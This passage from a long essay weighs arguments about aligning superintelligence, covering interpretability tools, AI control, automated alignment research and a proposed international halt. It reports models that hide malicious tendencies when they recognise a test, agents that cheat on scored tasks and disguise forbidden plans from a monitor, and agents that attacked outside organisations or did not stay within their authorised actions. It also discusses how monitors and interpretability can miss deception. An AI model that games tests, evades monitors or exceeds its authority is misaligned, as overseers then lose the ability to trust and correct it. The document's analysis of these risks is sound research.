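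Another commenter gave a more technical reason for caution. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the system ends up with it. If the system understands the world poorly, describing human values might take 1,000 bits, and describing "get high ratings from people" might take 990. The gap is 10 bits, so the system is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely to end up with human values than with the other goal. If the system then learns a great deal about people, the descriptions might shrink to 30 and 20 bits. Both goals are now much easier to describe, but the gap is still 10 bits, so human values are still 1,024 times less likely.

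These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real gap. If it shrank to one bit, human values would still be half as likely as the rival goal. The commenter argues that a better understanding of values doesn't show that the gap has shrunk.

Grace is more optimistic. She points out that leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when writing values from memory, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Programs that learn to draw faces from thousands of photographs almost never do. She suspects that people came to believe that values are fragile when the plan seemed closer to writing them down, and didn't reconsider when learning from data became the main approach.

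This is a good reply to the worry about boredom. But Grace mentions an exception, where training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. The comparison with faces doesn't cover that case, because a program that draws faces has no goals that would lead it to draw noses only when someone is checking.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) adds that developers can instil a kind of behaviour more easily when they have many examples of it. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that the hard part would be getting an AI system to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world. There are no examples of people doing that but a great many of people acting on human values, so the essay argues that human values should be much easier to instil than a single strange goal.

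Yudkowsky isn't sure a superintelligence should have everyday morality. In the exchange with Barnett, he says he would rather give it values such as having a low impact on the world, which the training text can't teach because people don't have them. Someone replied that people do write about such ideas. That is true, but such text may teach a system to explain an idea without providing many examples of anyone living by it.

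### Stating values and acting on them

A language model can explain what is wrong with lying and still lie. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, according to Leike, though it could presumably have given that explanation. This doesn't show that such a model only predicts human values and has none of its own, since people also lie while believing that lying is wrong. One commenter on Barnett's essay asks how anybody could claim to know what a language model really wants. Another thinks that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part was always getting powerful systems to care robustly. He says he would be more hopeful if developers could make a model that nobody can talk out of its rules, without adding a separate filter to catch the failures.

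Some experimental evidence now links stating a value to acting on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's Claude models to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations measurably improved even without the interruption, although they hadn't trained that behaviour. After the training, concepts such as "ethical" and "honest" were active inside the model in those situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

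This is encouraging because it suggests that training what a model would say can change what it does. The removal also makes it hard to argue that the new concepts have no effect on behaviour. But the behaviour had room to improve before this training, so learning about ethics from human text hadn't been enough.

Gurnee and colleagues also report that a model sometimes represents the fact that it is being tested, with concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed these representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore depended on recognising the test, so measuring only how often it acted on its stated values would have given too high a figure.

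Developers have avoided having to write down human values because systems learn about them from data. These systems can also judge questions of value about as well as an ordinary person, and they reached that level sooner than MIRI expected. Developers still don't know how to get a powerful system to act on those values when nobody is checking. Barnett would call this the remaining part of a partly solved problem, while Yudkowsky would say it was the problem all along. Both could accept that language models have made it less likely that safety requires a written list of values, and that this doesn't settle whether safety requires alignment.

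### Who says that we must read the network

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, people naturally want to look inside it. This leads some to claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe without being able to read what the network is computing.

A language model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Its developers choose the data and the training method, but they don't design the mechanisms that result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant on a trellis in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants researchers to get much better at interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a network are doing, because he thinks behaviour is poor evidence about deception. Asking an AI system whether it is deceptive may tell you something, but you can't rely on the answer.

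Amodei's essay is easy to misread as claiming that safety requires interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, set out in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He then reread the essay, found that Amodei hadn't quite claimed this, and added a correction. Nanda says he used to believe the stronger claim himself.

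Amodei says it would be "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. But he also says that understanding them isn't all or nothing, because each advance improves the chances. Anyone who claims that we need interpretability therefore has to say how much we need. They could mean a full explanation of what a network does, a scan that finds most problems, or an occasional useful glimpse.

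Amodei wants the scan, which he calls an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and he would bet strongly on having the scan itself by 2030 to 2035. But he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He concluded that more people should work on the scan, and that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to finish it. He did not conclude that the scan must be unnecessary, as someone making the unmet-requirement argument would.

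He acknowledges that much work remained. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The researchers had also traced some of the steps by which features combine. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team secretly planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

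### Nanda's case against relying on it

Nanda agrees that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, but he objects that people demand more rigour from behavioural tests than from interpretability. Our best tools for reading a network make errors, and even if they improve, it is hard to prove that a network contains no deception, because the search could have missed it.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that explanations so far account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. Nanda added that a superintelligence might be able to hide something from people who thought they understood it.

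He therefore wants several imperfect defences. One is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another is to question many copies of the model while they can't coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability is useful alongside these because its errors are likely to be different.

Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive systems and an internal scan also catches 80%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of these systems. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which would require five independent defences this good. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the scan catches only 40% of the systems that the tests missed, both will miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%.

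Nanda doesn't expect any current method to be highly reliable against a superintelligence. He concludes that people must either refrain from building it, use AI systems that are less than superintelligent to research better methods, or "roll the dice".

### The comparison with brains

People sometimes reply that we trust pilots and surgeons even though nobody can read a human brain neuron by neuron. Amodei similarly notes in a footnote that we understand many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies and the development of the brain.

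The comparison with pilots shows that we can sometimes trust a mind without understanding its internals. But we trust pilots for reasons that may not apply to AI systems. We have long experience of people, a pilot usually wants to land safely because she is on the plane, and there is a second pilot beside her. Pilots also can't usually hide their intentions for an entire career by working out when they are being tested. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue that we don't need to understand an AI system's internals has to say what would replace these reasons for trust.

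One candidate is AI control, which means restricting what a system can do so that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried to. A researcher in this field, commenting on Nanda's essay, says that the field's work so far assumes that nobody can read the system's reasoning at all, and relies mostly on what the system can't do. That would be a real bypass, because a system's reasoning doesn't matter if the system can't act on it. But a more capable system can do more, and it will be harder to say what a superintelligence can't do. Nanda values these methods mainly for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent.

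His own team has also lowered its aim, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it can test on today's models (Nanda 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). In one case that influenced him, a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by if other techniques fill the gaps. That is about 81% of the concepts overall, which might be very useful but is far below 99.9%.

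### What the new lens reads and misses

The research by Gurnee and colleagues is a good test of how much anyone can now read of a network's internals. As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers calculated how small changes to these numbers would affect the words the model was likely to produce, immediately or later on. They averaged the results over a thousand pieces of text to find which words a pattern of numbers generally tends to lead to. The resulting tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, lists the words a model is ready to produce in the middle of a task, whether or not it ever produces them.

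In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" at one stage of processing and "seven" at a later one, the same order in which a person would do the calculation.

They also checked that the model was using what the lens showed. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer", and the model said "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it said "rugby".

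Then they divided the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens can read and the part that it can't. The readable part typically made up only 6% or 7% of the variance (a measure of how much the numbers vary). They made both parts equally strong and tried the swap with each. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part did so in only 5%, and that fell to zero when they prevented the concept from re-entering the readable part.

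So the lens finds a small part of the activity, at most 10% of the variance in any layer, that matters a great deal for what a model can report. Much of the rest may be routine processing, so the lens doesn't necessarily miss 90% of the model's thoughts. Anthropic says that when its researchers prevented Claude from using this part, it still talked normally but lost its more advanced reasoning.

An experiment with Spanish shows that the lens can't explain everything a model does. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe how the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal concept "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it continued the passage in Spanish, so the information that determined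 which language it wrote in was somewhere else.

If a model works out a deceptive plan step by step, the lens has a good chance of showing some of the steps. In models that researchers had trained to misbehave, it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". But a harmful habit might work more like the model's habit of continuing in Spanish, in which case the lens could show nothing unusual. The lens also reads only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

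Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, so it helps that Nanda, who works at a competitor, has checked their work. He writes in the same commentary that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but he doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique would flag everything important without many false alarms.

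False alarms are a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose a model forms a deceptive plan in one conversation out of every 1,000, and the lens shows suspicious words in 80% of those conversations and 5% of the honest ones. In 100,000 conversations, the lens will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one alarm in 63 will be real. An investigator with time to follow up might find that list useful, but a company couldn't rely on it to decide automatically whether to shut a system down.

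The experiment on ethical reflection raises another difficulty. Reading a network's internal states is attractive partly because developers have trained the model's output to sound friendly but haven't trained those states in the same way. If they start to, and words such as "honest" appear there more often, the words may become weaker evidence that the model is honest. In this experiment the words did seem to affect the model's behaviour. But an auditor would have to check this again for each new model, and would probably want a way of reading it that its developers hadn't trained on.

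Developers have partly bypassed the need to understand a network's internals. For today's systems, they combine behavioural tests, restrictions and a partial understanding of the internals, and nobody has shown that safety at this level requires a full explanation. Nobody yet knows how much of a superintelligence's internals people would need to understand to make it safe. Those who think this understanding is necessary point to the weakness of behavioural evidence, which is a good reason for concern but doesn't rule out every other approach. The argument for managing without it relies mostly on restrictions designed for weaker systems. If those restrictions fail against a stronger system, people will still need a reason to trust it, and a better way of understanding its internals is one of the few things that might provide one.

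## Must it work the first time, and can AI systems do the work?

People usually come to trust a new machine by running it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky thinks this method will fail for superintelligence, because at some point somebody will run an AI system that can defeat any human attempt to correct it. The first time this happens is the first critical try, and if the system has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to fix them.

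Yudkowsky expects that if people could go back four years whenever an AI system destroyed everything, they would know within a century which ideas worked. He and Soares develop the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't go and fix it once it is in space.

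Part of the claim is true by definition. If a critical try is one whose failure nobody can repair, it has to succeed. But the claim also includes two debatable predictions: that there will be a critical try, and that practice on weaker systems won't prepare people well enough for it.

There would be no critical try if nobody ever ran such a system, or if some restriction kept even a superintelligence correctable. Yudkowsky doubts that either will happen. Developers could choose to build only systems too weak to be dangerous, but he points out that this wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one six months later. Whether governments could stop that other developer is a separate question. Alignment researchers argue most over the prediction about practice.

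### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of Irving's co-authors on debate, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often slides from this to the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. For example, researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and can test remedies on them.

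Yudkowsky says that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems first. So the disagreement is about how much that information will be worth.

Christiano thinks the lack of a second chance is a bigger problem for institutions than for science. If an airline's planes keep crashing, it has to fix them or go out of business. But a company can probably sell useful AI systems without having solved alignment, so nothing will force it to solve the problem until it is too late. On this view, people could learn enough in time to solve alignment and still not do it.

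Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because some problems may not appear until systems are dangerous. For example, a system might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Lacking other evidence, he guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence would appear before this one, and the rest only after systems had started hiding things.

Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that it doesn't make the whole problem much harder. The later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, since otherwise everyone dies, and once they have solved it they can study those problems. If the chance of solving deception is 50% and the chance of then solving the rest is 80%, the chance of solving everything is 40%. It would be a mistake to lower the 80% because deception is hard.

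This is correct, but it assumes researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, they will study the remaining problems in a system that is misleading them.

The two also disagree about how abrupt the change will be. Yudkowsky returns to the example of contraception, which people invented late in their evolution, during a burst of new technology. He expects a rapid gain in capability to break many AI safeguards at about the same time.

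Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these humans ran the breeding, it might keep working far beyond that range, though he expects it would eventually break down. He also expects developers to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually get smarter, which would avoid a single large jump from safe conditions to dangerous ones.

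*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that we can learn roughly nothing about aligning AI from evolution. Evolution could change how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it couldn't shape their values directly, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that they could have come to value. Training acts on a system's values more directly, and the system will presumably have a concept of human values while it is being trained. The essay adds that existing ways of aligning models have usually worked well with new capabilities, and predicts that this will continue, with some ordinary engineering trouble.

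### Do the lessons carry over?

Even if Christiano is right that capability grows smoothly, there will still be a first system that can defeat attempts to correct it. A system that knows it would lose a conflict with people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and it loses that reason once it could win. A small increase in capability might therefore produce a large change in behaviour, although behaviour need not change if the system behaved well because it had the intended goals.

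So whether the lessons carry over depends on why the weaker systems behaved well, and their good behaviour doesn't reveal the reason.

How you count successes also matters. Suppose a company has released 20 models, and all of them ended up behaving acceptably, but 12 needed repairs after release. For ordinary purposes, the company has succeeded 20 times out of 20. But nobody can make repairs after a critical try, so the relevant figure is the 8 out of 20, or 40%, that were right the first time.

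That figure might be too low, because companies take less care when mistakes do little harm. It might be too high if the critical step is unlike the earlier ones. Either way, Leike's evidence that models improved after some early ones had misbehaved mostly suggests that developers can fix problems. It is a weaker guide to how often they will get things right before anything has gone wrong.

Each side can cite incidents from 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also investigated, and reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly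 configured tests, the earliest in April.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Someone who expects correction to work can say that people survived these incidents, the companies traced the attacks to their own systems, and OpenAI kept a faulty model from the public. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can reply that OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July. People survived the nine-day delay because the agents couldn't use it to put themselves beyond correction.

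The shelved release is better evidence than the July attack that developers can correct their mistakes, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model. But it still counts as a failure to get things right the first time, because what OpenAI had learned from earlier models wasn't enough to keep this one within its limits when testing began.

Researchers can test whether lessons carry over by developing a method on a weak model and applying it unchanged to a stronger one. No such test can safely include a system that could stop people from correcting it, but a method that kept working as the gap between the models grew would deserve more trust than one that needed adjusting each time. Some of the best recent tests come from attempts to get AI systems to do alignment research.

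### Handing the work to AI systems

When people say that nobody knows how to do X, they usually mean that no human does. AI systems might work out how to align a superintelligence even if people wouldn't have done so in time. The superintelligence would still be aligned, so this wouldn't be a bypass. It would make K true, and it wouldn't matter whether N was true.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plan might work before criticising it. The paper was written at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Irving is a co-author.

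People start with an AI agent that can do research, and confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Copies of this agent work with people on how to align a slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that the new one isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent joins the work and helps align its successor. People do less of the research at each stage, and no agent has to align anything much more capable than itself.

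The plan needs every handover to go right. If each one independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is about 60%.

Christiano thinks AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He expects that by the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, and asks why AI systems should solve alignment if humans can't. AI systems would also speed up the work that makes them more dangerous.

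### What the agents have managed

Anthropic has tried this with its own models. Its post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) discusses whether language models could help to align themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a small version of the problem of supervising something smarter than yourself. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model, and those labels were often wrong.

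Wen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 75% after learning from the weak teacher has closed three quarters of the gap, so the method scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

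But when the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the larger model knew. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

In a later experiment with better results, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. (Anthropic's blog uses a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) The "well-characterized" in the paper's title matters because researchers already had tests for all ten.

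For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, in training runs of about half an hour each. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

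The score measured how far a method moved the model from its starting point towards perfect behaviour on three to five tests. The researchers combined the results using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so that an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

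According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten problems. The best methods also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience of AI safety research to propose methods, giving each of them up to eight hours. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

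The comparison isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never found out how it did, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Some of those methods will have scored well by luck, so the unseen tests are better evidence than the winning scores.

In another part of the work, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version.

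This is close to what the plan needs from each handover, but there are reasons for caution. The two models were almost equally capable by Chen and colleagues' measure. Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that produced the 65%, so you would expect it to do well there. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

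The researchers also found that agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these cases were fairly harmless, with an agent resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by luck. In a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, but it says this may not be true of future models.

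### When nobody has written the test

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model access, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

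They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. But the agents had handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the work. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

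One of the questions was how to detect when a model is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". People make the same mistake when they call X a requirement after a brief search for alternatives. The agent had pointed out this flaw in its final review, but the conclusion stayed in the paper.

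Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failings, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so their results differ mostly because of the task. Chen and colleagues gave the model a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues gave it only a question. How much AI systems can speed up alignment research therefore depends on how much of that research consists of improving scores.

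Suppose aligning a superintelligence would take people 20 years, and a test can score the results of 80% of the work. If AI agents do that part a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job takes 4 + 0.16 years, or a little over four instead of 20. Making the agents even faster would save at most another two months, because nearly all the remaining time goes to work that no test can score.

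Chen and colleagues recognise this difficulty. Agents have nothing to work towards if a problem is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Some failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether something works.

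### Who checks the result

If the agents announce that they have solved alignment, somebody still has to decide whether to believe them. Christiano thinks people could check such work, because in almost every field verifying a result is much easier than producing one. Leike's case for handing research to AI systems relies on the same idea.

Some work is clearly easier to check than to do. You can check a solution to a sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to find. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can check work of this kind, including mathematical proofs and the code for an experiment. They doubt that people can reliably judge what a hundred reassuring experiments show about a system that nobody has yet run in dangerous conditions. Experts can disagree about such questions, or all make the same mistake.

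Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be worse with AI. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. If training leaves an agent with 100 bad habits and reviewers notice 90, training it further until they stop complaining may remove only those 90. Its work will then look perfect to the reviewers, even though ten bad habits remain.

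Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent writing a test for scheming might give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose, and the model being tested would then know when to behave. Agents could also produce far more research than people can read, and some of it may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the plan, it could fail and leave people confident in a system that isn't safe.

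Even if every result is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine them. Suppose you give a new system an even chance of scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which would be half as likely if the system were scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a one in five chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would have produced the same ten results. The probability of scheming is then about 17%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

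AI systems could help with the checking, but it is hard to know how far to trust them. The reviewing tool that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents rejected every draft, and the human experts agreed with it. Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the tool would have recognised a good one. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

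Debate and similar methods try to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this is worth pursuing, but some of the parts may still be hard to judge. They also say that no existing method satisfactorily combines evidence with shared sources of error. They propose practising on research whose answers are already known. One agent would hide errors in a collection of papers, and a team of people and other agents would try to find them. This would show which errors reviewers miss, at least when the errors come from today's agents.

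Science has usually progressed even when scientists misjudged which theories were right. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, and later experiments and theories corrected them. Their mistake could last for decades without killing anyone. If people wrongly approve an AI system that they can still correct, they may also find out in time and try again. Before the handover to the first system that could stop them from correcting it, their assessment has to be right, even if AI systems did all the research behind it.

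## When the remedy needs governments or rivals to agree

If nobody can be sure of that assessment, people could postpone the handover until they know more. One company could do this immediately, but if its rivals carried on, one of them would soon reach the same point, perhaps with less care. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for governments to enforce a worldwide halt by treaty.

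It is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing to this. Anyone who therefore concludes that the danger must be smaller than the book claims, or that safety must not require a halt, is making the unmet-requirement argument with a treaty as X.

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The danger is real. If AI companies carry on as they are, there is a serious chance of catastrophe.
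- The remedy is needed. Nothing less than a halt would reduce that chance enough.
- The remedy is feasible. Governments could agree on a halt and enforce it in time.

Experiments on AI systems are evidence about the danger. Whether a halt is needed depends on how well alternatives such as alignment research or milder laws would work. The feasibility of a halt depends on politicians and inspectors, and how senators would vote is not evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have.

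### Twelve percent and four percent

A calculation by the political writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, shows how a single number can mix these claims. Hanania lists eight reasons why AI might not kill everyone and gives each a probability, which he says he made up. For example, he gives a 30% chance that alignment will turn out to be easy and a 35% chance that AI research will stall. Only one of the eight has to be right for humanity to be safe. If they are independent, the chance that all eight are wrong is:

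0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.12

He then allows a 40% chance that nobody can do anything about the danger, and a 40% chance that politics would block a solution if there was one. That leaves 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%. The full set of possibilities looks like this:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| No danger | 88% |
| Danger, and no solution exists | 0.12 × 0.4 = 4.8% |
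| Danger, and politics blocks the solution | 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.9% |
| Danger, and politics allows the solution | 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.3% |

The 4% is the chance both that AI threatens everyone and that people can do something about it. The chance that AI threatens everyone is still 12%.

Suppose a new president vows never to sign a treaty, and you cut the chance that politics allows a solution from 0.6 to 0.1. The last row falls from 4.3% to 0.7%. But if people avert every catastrophe they can, the chance that one happens rises from 7.7% to 11.3%. Somebody who read the last row as "the risk from AI" would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

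Hanania describes his 4% correctly, and he thinks it is high enough that people should work on the problem. He wants them to look for technical fixes rather than lobby for government control, because he expects AI to be a huge benefit if it doesn't destroy us and thinks frightened politicians might delay it indefinitely. This is an objection to the harm the remedy could do, and it deserves an answer even from someone who believes the 12%.

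The 12% isn't very solid. Hanania admits that some of his reasons overlap. One is that AI systems won't seek power unless somebody programs them to, which may be one way for alignment to be easy. He also says that two of his doubts about intelligence are similar. Leaving out one reason from each pair raises the 12% to 22%, but he expects that reasons he hasn't thought of would lower it. A commenter objects to the whole method because you could also list many ways for AI to kill everyone and point out that only one has to happen. All of these points are about the danger itself, and Hanania is right not to include "a treaty would be hard to get" among his eight reasons.

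### What reviewers of the book objected to

Some reviewers addressed the danger itself, and their points don't depend on whether anyone could get a treaty. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, says the only question that matters is whether the book is right. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) finds the case for the danger unsettled. A favourable *Book Review* on LessWrong accepts the book's main claim with the word "probably" added before "dies".

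According to the review in India's World, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, many readers will dismiss the proposed halt as impossible. They may be right about the halt. A reader makes a mistake only if she goes on to infer that a superintelligence would be safe, or that something easier than a halt would be enough. (People also sometimes doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, which is called solution aversion.)

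The *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues instead that the book is a poor foundation for a movement. Yudkowsky and Soares want 100,000 people to rally in Washington for a treaty, but the reviewer is shocked by how little effort they put into explaining how AI systems work. This criticism could be true even if the book is right about everything else.

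Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes a related disagreement, in which people who already worry about AI differ over what to say. Some think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with governments and companies. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might respond to a blunt one.

A proposal that nobody will adopt can be bad policy, because campaigners have limited time and influence. Suppose the danger is 12%. A treaty would remove nine tenths of it, but a campaign for one has a 2% chance of success. A law requiring safety tests would remove one tenth, and a campaign for that has a 50% chance. On average, the treaty campaign reduces the danger by 0.02 × 0.9 × 12, or about 0.2 percentage points, and the testing campaign reduces it by 0.5 × 0.1 × 12, or 0.6 points.

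On these figures, people should campaign for the tests. But even if they win, the danger is still 10.8%, so they can't conclude that the treaty was unnecessary. If the treaty campaign had a 10% chance of success instead of 2%, it would reduce the danger by about 1.1 points on average and would be the better choice. Most people who call a treaty impossible haven't tried to estimate that chance.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

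Anthropic has had to decide what to do about a requirement it couldn't meet alone. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for its own work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined several levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

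*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained the change by saying the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

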